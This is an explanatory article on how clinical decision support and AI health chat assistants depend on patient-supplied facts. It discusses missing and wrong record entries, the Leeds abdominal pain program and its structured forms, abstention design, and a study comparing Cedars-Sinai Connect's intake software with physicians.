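# What clinical decision support teaches about AI assistants that rely on what users tell them

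## How decision support and chat assistants get their information

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a risk score or a warning about a particular patient. The first such programs date from the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) reports that these early programs took a long time to use, worked poorly with other software and were rarely used outside universities. Today decision support is often built into the electronic health record, and drug warnings are among its most common outputs.

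A general assistant is a conversational AI system meant for any subject and open to anyone, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. More than 300 million people a week use ChatGPT alone for health questions, according to OpenAI's announcement *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 23, 2026).

Decision support software and chat assistants both work from a description of the patient because they can't examine the patient. A gap in that description can do as much harm as a flaw in the medical reasoning.

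### The forms of decision support

A diagnostic program takes symptoms and findings and returns a list of diseases that could explain them. DXplain is a long-established example. In a randomized trial that Sutton and colleagues describe, 87 family medicine residents took a test of 30 clinical cases, and those with DXplain scored 84% against 74% for those without it. (The usual name for a written patient case that serves to test people or systems is a vignette.)

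A risk calculator turns a few facts into a probability. British general practitioners have long used one called QRISK2, which estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years from age, blood pressure, smoking and other entries.

Alerts appear while clinicians are working, often as they prescribe. The pilot trial *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024) concerned alerts about the wrong dose of a blood thinner, most often one that was too low. Clinicians changed the prescription in 34% of 243 encounters.

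The newest form of decision support is the language model adviser, which reads and writes ordinary prose. Clinics in Nairobi have used one that reads the clinician's notes during the visit and flags likely mistakes.

Many older tools use if–then rules, such as "if the patient is over 65 and takes drug A, warn against drug B." These rules need each fact in a particular field and form. A language model can handle far more varied wording, but it too has only the facts that somebody wrote down.

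### From the patient's body to the program

McEvoy, Gandhi and colleagues describe a case from Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Massachusetts, in *Enhancing problem list documentation in electronic health records using two methods*. People who have had a splenectomy, the removal of the spleen, are more prone to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and need extra vaccines. Software can remind doctors of those vaccines, but only if the splenectomy is on the patient's coded list of problems or procedures. One patient's record did not properly document the operation. The patient did not get the recommended vaccine against pneumococcal bacteria, developed pneumococcal sepsis and lost several digits.

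Somebody has to notice a fact before it can reach a decision support system or a chat assistant. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, and a patient may blame weeks of tiredness on work.

The patient then has to mention it. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (2018), Levy, Scherer and colleagues asked 4,510 US adults whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven kinds of fact, such as that they took a certain medicine or had not understood an instruction. In the younger of two online samples, 81% had done so, compared with 61% in the older one. The most common reason was fear of being judged or lectured. These figures include people who had withheld something only once, and neither sample was drawn at random from the population. The survey also missed facts that people left out without realizing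 it.

A clinician can learn a fact the patient hasn't mentioned by asking about it, but can also interrupt before the patient mentions it. Classic studies found that clinicians interrupted after about 18 to 23 seconds, according to *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* (2022), though some of the interruptions served to clarify. One remedy is a structured history, in which the clinician or a program asks every patient with a given complaint the same fixed or rule-guided set of questions and records the answers in set fields.

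What a patient says may still not reach the record. For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 bedside visits on surgical ward rounds at two hospitals and compared the talk with the notes. Of 1,230 points that mattered directly to the patient's progress, the notes left out 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient said she still felt nauseous, but her note reads "Denies nausea or vomiting". Accuracy depended heavily on which intern wrote the note, with scores ranging from 35.5% to 88.9%. Everyone knew they were being filmed, so notes from ordinary rounds may be less accurate.

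The next step is coding, which means turning a phrase in a note into an entry from a standard list, and a great deal of information can be lost here. In earlier work, McEvoy and colleagues found that 71% of patients whose charts mentioned a splenectomy did not have it on the problem list. Across 17 conditions, they estimated that the list's completeness ranged from 4.7% for poor kidney function to 78.5% for breast cancer. The doctors who wrote the notes knew about these conditions, but the software did not have them in a form it could use.

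At the last step, the program reads whatever the record contains. *Applying STOPP Guidelines in Primary Care Through Electronic Medical Record Decision Support* (Price, Davies and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of 40 rules against risky prescriptions for older people, comparing Canadian family practices that had the rules with practices that did not. After 16 weeks the rules had made no measurable difference. The software flagged only 2.6% to 4% of possible cases at the start, though earlier studies had led the researchers to expect about 20%. Incomplete problem lists explain much of the gap. Among patients taking a medicine for gout, only 8% in one group and 12% in the other had gout on the list. The trial was also small, with eight practices instead of the planned 24, and doctors complained that the warnings appeared on a separate part of the screen, so it cannot show whether the rules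 would work on good data. It does show that when a record is nearly empty, the software may give no warning, just as it would if the prescribing were safe.

A program can also fail when nothing is wrong with the record. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a summary on the US government's patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, lists causes including software updates, mismatched data fields and accidentally disabled rules.

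### What an empty field means

A penicillin allergy, for example, is absent if a nurse asked about it and the patient has none, but unknown if nobody asked. If the record shows a blank in both cases, a program that reads it cannot tell them apart.

An entry can also be wrong, like the note about nausea, or out of date. Medicine lists go out of date easily. OpenAI warns users who connect their medical records to ChatGPT that a drug may stay on the list after they stop taking it. At one hospital in Sutton and colleagues' overview, the medication list showed what the pharmacy had handed out, so staff still had to ask patients what they took. An unknown fact calls for a question, but a wrong or outdated one is harder to catch because the field is filled in and looks like any other.

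Designers have to decide what a program does when a value is missing. It can fill in a default, such as "no" or the population average. It can impute the value, which means estimating it from known values. For example, a patient prescribed gout medicine probably has gout. It can ask for the value. Or it can abstain, which means withholding its recommendation because it has too little information or confidence. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) recommends abstention when the input is insufficient. It calls the alternative an "unsafe failure mode", in which the program reports a low risk of disease while relevant data are missing and the clinician can't tell how weak the prediction is.

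A conversation with a general assistant has no form fields, so nothing on the screen shows when a user has left something out. For example, a user might write three sentences about a rash without mentioning that they just started an antibiotic.

### Too much trust and too little attention

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out, and commission errors, in which a person acts on the system's wrong advice. Challen and colleagues report that the bias seems strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, so a program that gives no warning is especially risky when the problem list is empty.

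Decision support can also produce too many irrelevant warnings, which leads people to pay less attention to warnings, a problem called alert fatigue. In the hospital study *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* (2023), 56% of the critical alerts and 76% of the noncritical ones were irrelevant. The most common reason was poor performance by the software, including rules that needed refining as more data became available. Incomplete information therefore triggers unnecessary warnings as well as preventing necessary ones. At Partners HealthCare, the inquiry after the sepsis case found that doctors often failed to act on the vaccine reminders, a separate problem from the gaps in the lists.

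### Clinical tools and general assistants compared

| | Clinical decision support | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Range of questions | One task or a few, fixed in advance | Any subject, in any wording |
| Who supplies the facts | Clinicians, laboratories, devices and the health record | The user, sometimes with connected records |
| Who receives the advice | A clinician | Usually the person concerned, or a relative or friend |
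| Who can check it | The clinician, who can examine the patient and order tests | The user, often without training or tests |
| Who learns the outcome | Often the clinic or hospital | Often only the user |

The range of questions matters because designers of a narrow tool can list the facts it needs in advance. They know, for example, that a heart-risk calculator needs the patient's blood pressure. No one can list the facts needed to answer everything a person might ask a chat assistant.

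The assistant therefore relies on user-supplied context, the facts about a person's situation that it has only because the user stated or connected them. This removes most steps of the hospital path, along with the errors of interns and coders. The user still has to notice a fact and mention it, and the assistant may or may not ask. Patients may also feel less of the shame that keeps them quiet. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June, found that 18% use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Among people who use chatbots for health, however, 29% would be very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one, and 26% would be hardly or not at all comfortable.

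Connected records can fill some gaps. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let ChatGPT users in the United States link their medical records, and it asks them to remove old entries and add missing ones. Linked records help with laboratory results, which few people could type from memory. But if a record's problem list omits the splenectomy, the assistant may still lack that information, and the user is again expected to notice.

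The advice reaches a large and varied public. In the Pew survey, 34% of adults said they had used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons; 25% had used them to find out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. OpenAI's weekly count is broader because it includes fitness routines as well as frightening symptoms. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* (2026), which draws on a year of ChatGPT conversations from volunteers in the United States, found that health was the most common subject, at about one conversation in ten.

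Checking is hard for these users, partly because they often ask when clinics are closed. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported in January 2026 that about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, based on OpenAI's figures. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a web survey in which 63 people had used chatbots for health. Of these, 30 had followed the advice, but only 12 had cross-checked the information. The group was small, and both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, so these users were not especially credulous.

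The hospital network in the splenectomy case discovered that records were missing the operation and was able to correct many of them. It paid junior doctors $1.45 a chart to read 4,324 suspect records, and they added the operation to 2,668. However, nearly all health systems have had decision support malfunctions, according to AHRQ PSNet, and the underlying weaknesses often go undetected. Still, a hospital has later test results and sees many of its patients again, while the company behind a general assistant usually learns the outcome only if the user comes back and reports it.

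### Not knowing which facts matter

Suppose a man had his spleen removed after a car crash twenty years ago. He wakes with a fever, chills and aching muscles, and asks an assistant whether he can sleep it off. He is asking for triage, a decision about how urgently a person needs care. His symptoms fit flu, but they are also the first signs of an overwhelming infection that threatens people without a spleen. The operation is a red flag, a symptom or fact that makes a dangerous condition likely enough to need urgent action.

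He may well not mention his missing spleen. According to the review *Post-splenectomy Sepsis* (2020), 85% of people without a spleen do not know that they are more susceptible to infection. More generally, in the surveys by Levy and colleagues, people gave "I didn't think it mattered" as a reason for roughly a third or more of the facts they had kept from a clinician. Advice to rest and drink plenty of water would suit most people who type what he typed, but for him it would be under-triage, which means judging a case less urgent than it is. A doctor who asks every feverish patient about past operations would learn of the missing spleen even if the man didn't know why it mattered.

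## The Leeds forms for acute abdominal pain

In the early 1970s, surgeons in Leeds began testing structured histories on patients with sudden abdominal pain. They used a paper form and a computer program that worked out a likely diagnosis from the answers. In some later studies, one group of doctors had the form without the program, which helps to separate the value of the questions from that of the computer's advice.

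Acute abdominal pain is pain that has lasted a week or less and that no doctor has yet explained. It has more than 1,000 possible causes (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006, *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*), but a few account for most hospital cases. About half the patients have "non-specific" pain, which has no serious cause that anyone can find and usually goes away by itself. About a quarter have appendicitis and need an operation. If the surgeon waits too long, the appendix may perforate, and 1.7% of patients with a perforated appendix die, compared with 0.3% of those with an intact one. But a surgeon who operates at the first suspicion will operate on many people who don't need surgery.

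### How the program weighed the answers

The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds developed the program. A doctor questioned and examined the patient and filled in the form in ordinary English. The program compared these findings with the records of past patients whose illness had since become clear, and gave a probability for each of a few diseases.

The Leeds system used 36 items, according to Liu and colleagues. These were probably similar to the items on their own list of what a doctor should cover, which includes where the pain started and where it is now, what makes it worse, whether the patient has vomited, any earlier abdominal operations, and what the doctor feels when pressing on the abdomen, such as tenderness or tensing muscles. A patient at home could answer the questions about pain and vomiting but could not examine themselves as a trained doctor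 would.

The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of a disease after a finding equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of how common the finding is in people with the disease to how common it is in people without it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one in four patients who arrive with a certain kind of pain has appendicitis, so the odds of appendicitis are 1 to 3. The doctor learns that the pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, which past records show is four times as common in patients with appendicitis as in the others. The odds become 4 to 3, a probability of 4/7, or about 57%.

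The doctor could now ask whether the patient has lost their appetite. Suppose 82% of patients with appendicitis have, and 27% of the others. A "yes" multiplies the odds by 82/27, or about 3, which raises them to 12 to 3, a probability of 80%. A "no" multiplies them by 18/73, or about 0.25, which brings them back to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

If the doctor doesn't ask, the figure stays at 57%. That is correct given the information the program has, but it is the same whether the missing answer would have raised the figure to 80% or lowered it to 25%. A program that treated a missing answer as "no" would do worse, because it would show 25% for every patient whose doctor skipped the question.

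Multiplying the factors is correct only if the findings are independent of each other among people with the disease, and also among people without it, and often they aren't. If a second finding merely reflected the first, and the program multiplied by 4 again, the odds would rise to 16 to 3, a probability of 84%, although the doctor had learned nothing new. Statisticians call this simple version "naive" or "idiot's" Bayes because it assumes independence, and Liu and colleagues note that such double counting makes its predictions overconfident.

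### The first test, on 304 patients

During 1971 de Dombal's group followed 304 emergency patients on one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds. The researchers entered into the program what the registrar, a doctor senior to the house surgeons, had found on first seeing each patient. The treating doctors did not see the program's result. For most patients with a surgical illness, an operation later showed what was wrong.

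The program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6% of cases, the registrars in 77.0% and the house surgeons, the most junior of the three, in 72.2%. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior doctors identified 75. The program misdiagnosed non-specific pain as appendicitis in 6 patients, compared with 27 for the senior doctors.

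In two of the program's 25 failures, the doctors could not agree on the findings, so the researchers had nothing to enter and the program made no diagnosis. The group described this early example of abstention as failing safe but still counted both cases against the program. Eight more patients had conditions outside the program's list of seven, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, so it could not have diagnosed them correctly even with good data.

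These results, which the group published in 1972, show that a simple calculation could beat experienced surgeons when both had the same careful notes. But the conditions were favourable, because the program's developers tested it in their own hospital, on patients whom other doctors had already judged ill enough to admit. Liu and colleagues later measured the effect of such conditions across many tools for abdominal pain, using the diagnostic odds ratio, which measures how well a test separates people with a disease from people without it. The ratio was about eight times as high at the hospital where a tool originated as at an independent one, and about three times as high when the tool's developers evaluated it as when others did. Because the doctors in Leeds never saw the program's answers, the 1971 test could not show whether seeing them would have helped patients.

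### Eight hospitals, before and after

The large test of that came in the 1980s. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), which de Dombal co-wrote, reported on 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight English hospitals. The program now ran on small desktop machines such as the Commodore PET and the Apple IIe, and compared each new patient with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries. The study compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period, before the system arrived, with 12,662 from a test period in which doctors had the forms and, in most cases, the computer.

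The junior doctors who saw patients first made the right initial diagnosis in 45.6% of cases at baseline and 65.3% in the test period. The accuracy of diagnoses made after investigations and advice from colleagues rose from 57.9% to 74.2%. The share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had perforated by the time of surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Operations that found nothing needing surgery fell from 313 to 174 a year. Serious management errors, mainly delays of 24 hours or more to necessary surgery, fell from 0.9% of patients to 0.2%. Mortality fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but there were too few deaths to rule out chance.

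Adams and colleagues checked that the patients in the two periods were alike in age, sex, illnesses and how fast they arrived. But a before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of a new system from anything else that changed at the time, including the doctors' knowledge that they were now being watched. Whipps Cross Hospital in London also supplied 40% of the baseline patients but only 28% of the later ones, so the two pooled percentages describe somewhat different mixtures of hospitals. Results moved in much the same direction everywhere, so the change in mixture is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Liu and colleagues thought the centres had used such different designs that this was really eight studies, and that Adams and colleagues should not have reported them as one.

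The study also counted a case as an error when the first doctor recorded no diagnosis. This happened in 14.0% of cases at baseline and 2.0% during the test period, so part of the gain came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often, which is a different skill from working out what is wrong. Excluding patients without a diagnosis, accuracy rises from about 53% to about 67%, a gain of 14 points instead of the headline 20. This comparison may slightly understate the system's benefit, since the patients whom doctors used to leave undiagnosed were probably the difficult ones. Leaving the diagnosis blank can also cause harm if it delays surgery.

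Overall accuracy is also a weak measure because so many patients had the same diagnosis. At the three hospitals where emergency departments had the computer, about 63% of patients turned out to have non-specific pain. A doctor there who diagnosed everybody with non-specific pain would have been right about 63% of the time, close to the 65.3% that aided doctors reached across all the hospitals, but would have missed every case of appendicitis. The figures for perforations and needless operations are better evidence that care improved, because nobody could have lowered both by always guessing the most common diagnosis.

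The program itself was much less accurate than in 1971. In the 5,739 cases where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known, its first choice was right 68.2% of the time. Doctors had skipped it for some patients whose diagnosis they thought obvious, and including those patients raises the figure to just over 70%. Registrars had collected the findings in the original test, but much less experienced doctors collected them in this study. If a junior doctor misses a tender spot or records one that isn't there, the program bases its calculation on that mistake. Poorer findings are a likely reason for the drop, but the program was also being used outside its original hospital and on a wider range of patients, and the study did not measure these influences separately.

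### Forms with and without the computer

In four of the eight hospitals, the researchers tried to find out which part of the system was responsible for its effects. They divided 112 doctors into four groups, all of which used the structured forms. The first group used only the forms, the second also had the computer, the third also had feedback on its own performance, and the fourth had both.

Initial diagnostic accuracy was 45.7% at baseline, 56.7% with forms alone, and 64.8% with forms and the computer. When doctors also received feedback, every hospital averaged at least 68%. In a statistical analysis, the forms and the computer contributed about equally to the improvement.

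The forms alone were associated with a gain of 11 percentage points, before doctors had seen any computer advice. It is plausible that asking every patient the same questions makes doctors better at diagnosis, and the forms-only group is the study's best evidence for this. But no group worked without forms during the test period, so the 11 points come from comparing that period with an earlier one. The 8 points that the computer added come from comparing groups of doctors within the test period. Adams and colleagues argued that a staggered design in these hospitals dealt with the effect of being observed, but that would not remove every other difference between the two periods.

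Missing diagnoses matter here too. If the forms alone had reduced them by 12 points, as the full system did, and half of the new diagnoses were right, that would account for 6 of the 11 points without any improvement in the diagnoses doctors were already making. This is only a rough check on how large the effect could be, because the study does not give the number of missing diagnoses for each group.

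The rise in doctors' accuracy from 57% to 65% is also a little surprising, because the program itself was only 68% accurate and the doctors often worked without it. They ran it themselves in 44.5% of the cases where the study encouraged them to, and a research assistant ran it in another 29.6%. The program and the doctors may have made mistakes on different patients, so that a disagreement prompted the doctor to look again. Adams and colleagues thought the package as a whole had created a climate in which inexperienced doctors were keen to do the work properly, and they called it "facile" to credit the computer's feedback with all of the improvement.

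### Sutton's criticism

The sharpest critic was Graham Sutton (not the Sutton of the 2020 overview of decision support). *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989), a review of fifteen years of work on the acute abdomen, criticised the studies for poor trial design, bias, selective reporting and naive statistics. Sutton judged that the program lacked common sense and was less accurate than clinicians, but accepted that patients had done better where hospitals introduced it. The review attributed much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback, and urged researchers to work on those instead of the computer.

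Later that year, in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested the point about accuracy on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals. A program for acute abdominal pain was right in 48% to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version in 56% to 62%. Clinicians were right in 65% of cases at all three hospitals. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

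The Scottish figures are hard to reconcile with 91.8%, and they fit the pattern of tools that perform well where their developers test them, though they don't quite support so broad a conclusion. A program that is right less often than the doctor can still help if it catches some of the doctor's mistakes, and comparing their scores can't show whether it does. Finding out requires giving the program to some doctors and comparing their decisions with those of doctors without it, as the four English hospitals had tried to do.

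By then the system was falling out of use, even though it had been widely studied. *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain* (De Dombal, 1990) referred to studies of nearly 100,000 patients. But *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) found that of seven health districts in north-west England that had introduced such a system on trial in 1987, only two still used it routinely after 12 months. One likely reason was the time it took. In the 1986 study, three in ten of the doctors who answered a survey had complained that the system took too long when they were busy.

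### Teaching in place of advice

De Dombal's next comparison also suggested that case-by-case computer advice deserved less credit. De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, studied 12,506 patients at Whipps Cross and at Airedale, a hospital in rural Yorkshire. Some doctors had only structured forms, some also had the program's advice on each patient, and some had the forms and a computer package that taught them about abdominal pain in general.

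Each kind of support was associated with better diagnosis and decisions. Forms with advice did better than forms alone, which agrees with the 1986 result and counts against Sutton's view that the computer was irrelevant. But forms with teaching did at least as well as forms with advice. Doctors who have learned which findings matter, and have a form as a reminder to look for them, apparently gain little more from being given a probability for each patient. The study did not assign doctors at random, and de Dombal was again assessing the group's own system, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the size of the study might suggest.

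### Where the benefit arose

In 1992, Wellwood and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to trace the benefit, with results for 40 doctors and 5,193 patients at Whipps Cross. They reported only overall accuracy, so Liu and colleagues recalculated the results to find how many of the patients with appendicitis had received that diagnosis from the first doctor.

| What the doctors had | Patients | Appendicitis recognized at first diagnosis | Patients admitted |
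|---|---|---|---|
| No form or program | 1,610 | 29 of 102 (28%) | 43% |
| Form | 1,598 | 39 of 92 (42%) | 38% |
| Form and program | 986 | 35 of 73 (48%) | 39% |
| Form, program and monthly feedback | 999 | 26 of 57 (46%) | 34% |

Most of the improvement in recognizing appendicitis came with the form alone. Adding the program's advice raised recognition by another 6 percentage points, but the groups were so small that this could easily be chance. Even the improvement from the form was only borderline statistically significant. Whichever kind of help they had, the junior doctors still missed more than half of the appendicitis cases at first. Rates of perforation and needless surgery did not differ reliably between the groups.

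In the 1992 results, the group without a form is almost certainly the baseline period of the 1986 study. In the 1986 study, Whipps Cross had 1,611 patients in the baseline period, of whom 689 were admitted, and 3,583 in the test period, of whom 1,332 were admitted. In the 1992 results, the group without a form has 1,610 patients and 689 admissions, and the other three groups add up to exactly 3,583 patients and 1,332 admissions. Liu and colleagues treated the 1992 study as a randomized trial with four groups, which would make it the only study of the Leeds system with a proper control. If the group without a form is the old baseline, the evidence for the form's benefit again comes from a comparison with an earlier period, and the 1992 results re-analyse part of the 1986 evidence instead of independently confirming it. Comparisons among the other three groups are not affected.

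Doctors at Whipps Cross became better at telling who could safely go home, though it is less clear why. Admissions of patients with non-specific pain fell from 29% to 19%. Among patients with all other diagnoses, admissions rose from 72% to 78% by the counts in the 1986 study.

In their summary of the trial, Liu and colleagues attribute the major benefit to forms that required the doctor to record a diagnosis. That fits the fall in blanks in the 1986 study, but it complicates the case for structured questions, because the form combined questions about the patient with the required diagnosis and no study of the Leeds system tested one without the other. The program wasn't fully tested either, since its output was ready before the doctor's diagnosis in only 39% of eligible cases.

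### The 2006 review

Liu and colleagues reviewed every kind of tool for abdominal pain, from simple paper scores to neural networks. Their meta-analysis pooled 13 studies that compared a tool with unaided doctors in diagnosing appendicitis. The tools gave false alarms 0.62 times as often as the doctors did. They may have missed more real cases, at 1.34 times the doctors' rate, but the plausible range of 0.93 to 1.93 includes no difference. The reviewers concluded that such tools could help to confirm appendicitis but not to rule it out, and a patient deciding whether to stay at home mainly needs to rule it out.

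The studies varied a great deal, and all took place in hospitals. The review found no eligible study from general practice, where fewer than one in ten patients with acute abdominal pain has a serious disease that needs surgery.

The reviewers found 15 candidate studies of whether tools change what happens to patients and accepted one, the Whipps Cross trial. Wellwood was one of the ten reviewers. They described structured checklists, on paper or on a computer, as promising but in need of more research. They estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer-based tool, though this depends heavily on their assumptions.

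### A randomized trial of structured questions

*Effect of using protocols on medical care* (Lilford, Kelly and colleagues, 1992) gives better evidence that the questions themselves help. It reports a randomized trial with 2,424 women at their first antenatal visit to St James's University Hospital in Leeds. Midwives took the women's histories with an unstructured paper questionnaire, a structured one that included a checklist, or a computer that asked the questions and carried 101 clinical reminders. The researchers then counted the actions staff took in response to the risks and problems that came up, and ten obstetricians weighted each action by its importance.

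The unstructured questionnaire led to 1,063 actions, the structured one to 1,146 and the computer to 1,122. Weighted for importance, the scores were 1,987, 2,182 and 2,110, so the structured paper form did about 10% better than the unstructured one and the computer brought no further gain. The computer did better than paper on current symptoms but worse on obstetric and personal history.

Ten per cent is a smaller effect than the Leeds abdominal studies suggest, and the trial measured what staff did but not whether the women or their babies were healthier as a result. But the clinic used all three methods during the trial, so the comparison does not rely on data from an earlier period. The outcome also did not depend on whether someone had filled in a box for the diagnosis. The staff acted on more of the important information because the midwives had asked for it in a set way.

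## Chat intake at Cedars-Sinai Connect

The Leeds forms had the same questions for every patient with abdominal pain. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic for patients in California, software chooses the questions during a chat that takes about five minutes. A physician then sees the patient by video. The clinic opened in 2023 as a joint venture between the Los Angeles health system Cedars-Sinai and K Health, the technology company that makes the software.

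### From the first question to the video visit

A patient opens the clinic's app and types in a complaint. First-time users also add some personal details. The software then asks about symptoms and medical history, and patients answer 25 questions on average. Meanwhile, the software takes relevant information from the hospital record, such as chronic illnesses, medicines and allergies, so it does not depend entirely on what the patient remembers to mention.

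The patient next sees some conditions that could explain the symptoms, and can start a video visit. The physician's screen shows a summary of the complaint and the history first, then the software's ranked diagnoses and suggestions for prescriptions, lab tests and referrals. The physician talks to the patient and makes the final decision.

This software combines rules based on medical guidelines with several machine-learning models trained on the records of a large American telehealth clinic. It is not a language model like the one behind ChatGPT.

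The software also estimates the probability that each patient needs to go to an emergency department. If that probability falls in a middle range, the software abstains from its other advice and suggests only that the physician consider an emergency referral. The patient still gets a video visit, and the physician decides without further advice from the software.

The rule makes the software abstain only when it is unsure about urgency, so it can't catch a missing fact whose absence makes the case look safe. For example, wearing contact lenses makes a dangerous eye infection more likely. If a patient with a painful eye doesn't mention wearing them, the software might put the chance of an emergency well below the middle range and show its usual advice.

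### How reviewers rated the software and the physicians

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compares the software's first recommendation, made before the video call, with the physician's final decision in 461 visits from June and July 2024. The patients were adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental complaints. About two thirds of the visits were for respiratory complaints such as coughs and sore throats, and only four were for dental pain.

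The software and the physician agreed in 262 visits, or 56.8%. The study counted them as agreeing only if their diagnoses fell in the same group and their choices of drug, dose, type of laboratory test and referrals all matched. A difference in dose alone counted as disagreement, so not all of the other 43% involved an error.

Four experienced physicians reviewed all 199 disagreements and 85 randomly selected agreements. They read the patient's answers in the chat and a transcript of the video visit, then rated each side's plan as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. The researchers weighted the ratings to represent all 461 visits.

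The reviewers rated the software's plan optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physician's in 67.1%. They rated the software's plan potentially harmful in 2.8% and the physician's in 4.6%, though the margins of error overlap widely. They rated the two plans equally in 67.9% of visits, the software's higher in 20.8%, and the physician's higher in 11.3%.

Urinary complaints made up about a fifth of the visits but nearly two thirds of the software's net advantage. The software did better in 40.8% of these visits and the physician in 9.2%. In the other visits, the software did better in roughly 16% and the physician in roughly 12%. In Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), Joshua Pevnick, a senior author of the study, gave an example of what the software did well. It flagged urinary infections that might come from antibiotic-resistant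 bacteria and suggested a culture before any prescription, a fairly mechanical rule that a busy physician can easily skip.

The reviewers also explained their ratings in 111 visits where one side did better and at least one plan was inadequate or potentially harmful. The table gives the main reasons as shares of those visits. A dash means the study lists no such category for that side.

| What went wrong | Physician's plan was worse | Software's plan was worse |
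|---|---|---|
| Left out tests, or treated without them | 22.8% | 3.3% |
| Departed from guidelines | 16.3% | – |
| Left out an in-person referral | 15.2% | 5.9% |
| Overlooked a risk factor or red flag | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Sent the patient to an emergency department needlessly | – | 8.0% |
| Patient's account changed or was inconsistent | – | 6.2% |
| Wrong diagnosis | – | 4.4% |

Physicians prescribed antibiotics for viral infections, for example, and the software sent healthy young people with COVID-19 to the emergency department. Zeltzer and colleagues concluded that the software was better at identifying critical red flags, but in the reviewers' category for red flags the difference is only 4.4% against 3.1% of 111 visits, or about five visits against three. The gap in missing referrals is better evidence, since a physician who doesn't refer a patient may have missed a warning sign. The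 software missed some too, such as the significance of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and became breathless when lying down.

The 6.2% in which the patient's account changed comes to about seven visits. Some patients told the physician about a recent COVID-19 infection that they had left out of the chat, or contradicted what they had typed about shortness of breath. By then the software had already made the recommendation that the reviewers judged. Pevnick said that physicians "were better at eliciting a more complete history". Even after 25 questions and a look at the record, some facts came out only in conversation with a physician. The study doesn't show how often this happened, because the seven visits include only those in which the change affected the ratings enough to matter.

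### The visits without a recommendation

The clinic had 1,023 visits for acute symptoms during the study period, 733 of them for one of the five groups of complaints. The researchers removed 94 with incomplete records, leaving 639. The software had withheld its recommendation in 133 of these (21%). The researchers excluded those visits, along with 45 handled by a clinician other than a physician.

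The 77.1% figure therefore covers only visits in which the software's confidence was high enough for it to give full advice. Physicians also made decisions in the other visits, but nobody rated those decisions. Those visits were probably harder cases, since the software abstained when it was unclear whether the patient needed emergency care.

If the ratings for the 461 visits also hold for the 45 that other clinicians handled, the software would have given optimal advice in about 390 of all 639 visits, or 61%. Clinicians would have made optimal decisions in about 340 of the 506 visits where the software gave advice. They would outperform the software overall if they also made optimal decisions in 51 of the 133 visits where it abstained, or only 38%.

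This way of counting treats every abstention as a failure, even though withholding advice is useful when the advice would have been wrong. To find out how often the withheld advice was wrong, reviewers would have to rate it. Without those ratings, the study shows that a working clinic can use abstention routinely, but not that the software abstained in the right cases.

The incomplete records matter for a similar reason. In 55 of the 94, some or all of the patient's answers were missing, usually because of technical faults. Leaving them out was reasonable for a comparison of medical decisions, but it means the study can't show how the software performs when answers are missing.

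### How far the result can be trusted

The physicians had to scroll down to find the software's advice, so they may never have seen it. In the Cedars-Sinai statement, Caroline Goldzweig, the other senior author, called this the study's major uncertainty. If many physicians read the advice and followed it, their scores would have moved closer to the software's, and the study would understate the software's lead over unaided physicians. If few read it, the study compares the software with physicians working more or less alone. Either way, the study doesn't show whether reading the advice improves a physician's decisions.

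The reviewers knew which plan came from the software. In 114 of the 199 disagreements, the first two reviewers were so far apart that a third was needed, so they seem to have found many cases difficult. Eight of the eleven authors worked for K Health, which paid for the study, and its employees helped extract the data and conduct the reviews. The authors from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and controlled its interpretation, although Cedars-Sinai is K Health's partner in the clinic.

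The rating scale may also have favoured the software, because a plan had to follow guidelines to be rated optimal and the software contains rules based on guidelines. The reviewers considered context, such as a patient's travel plans, but they read transcripts and did not watch the videos. If a physician made a decision because of how a patient looked or breathed, the transcript might not show why.

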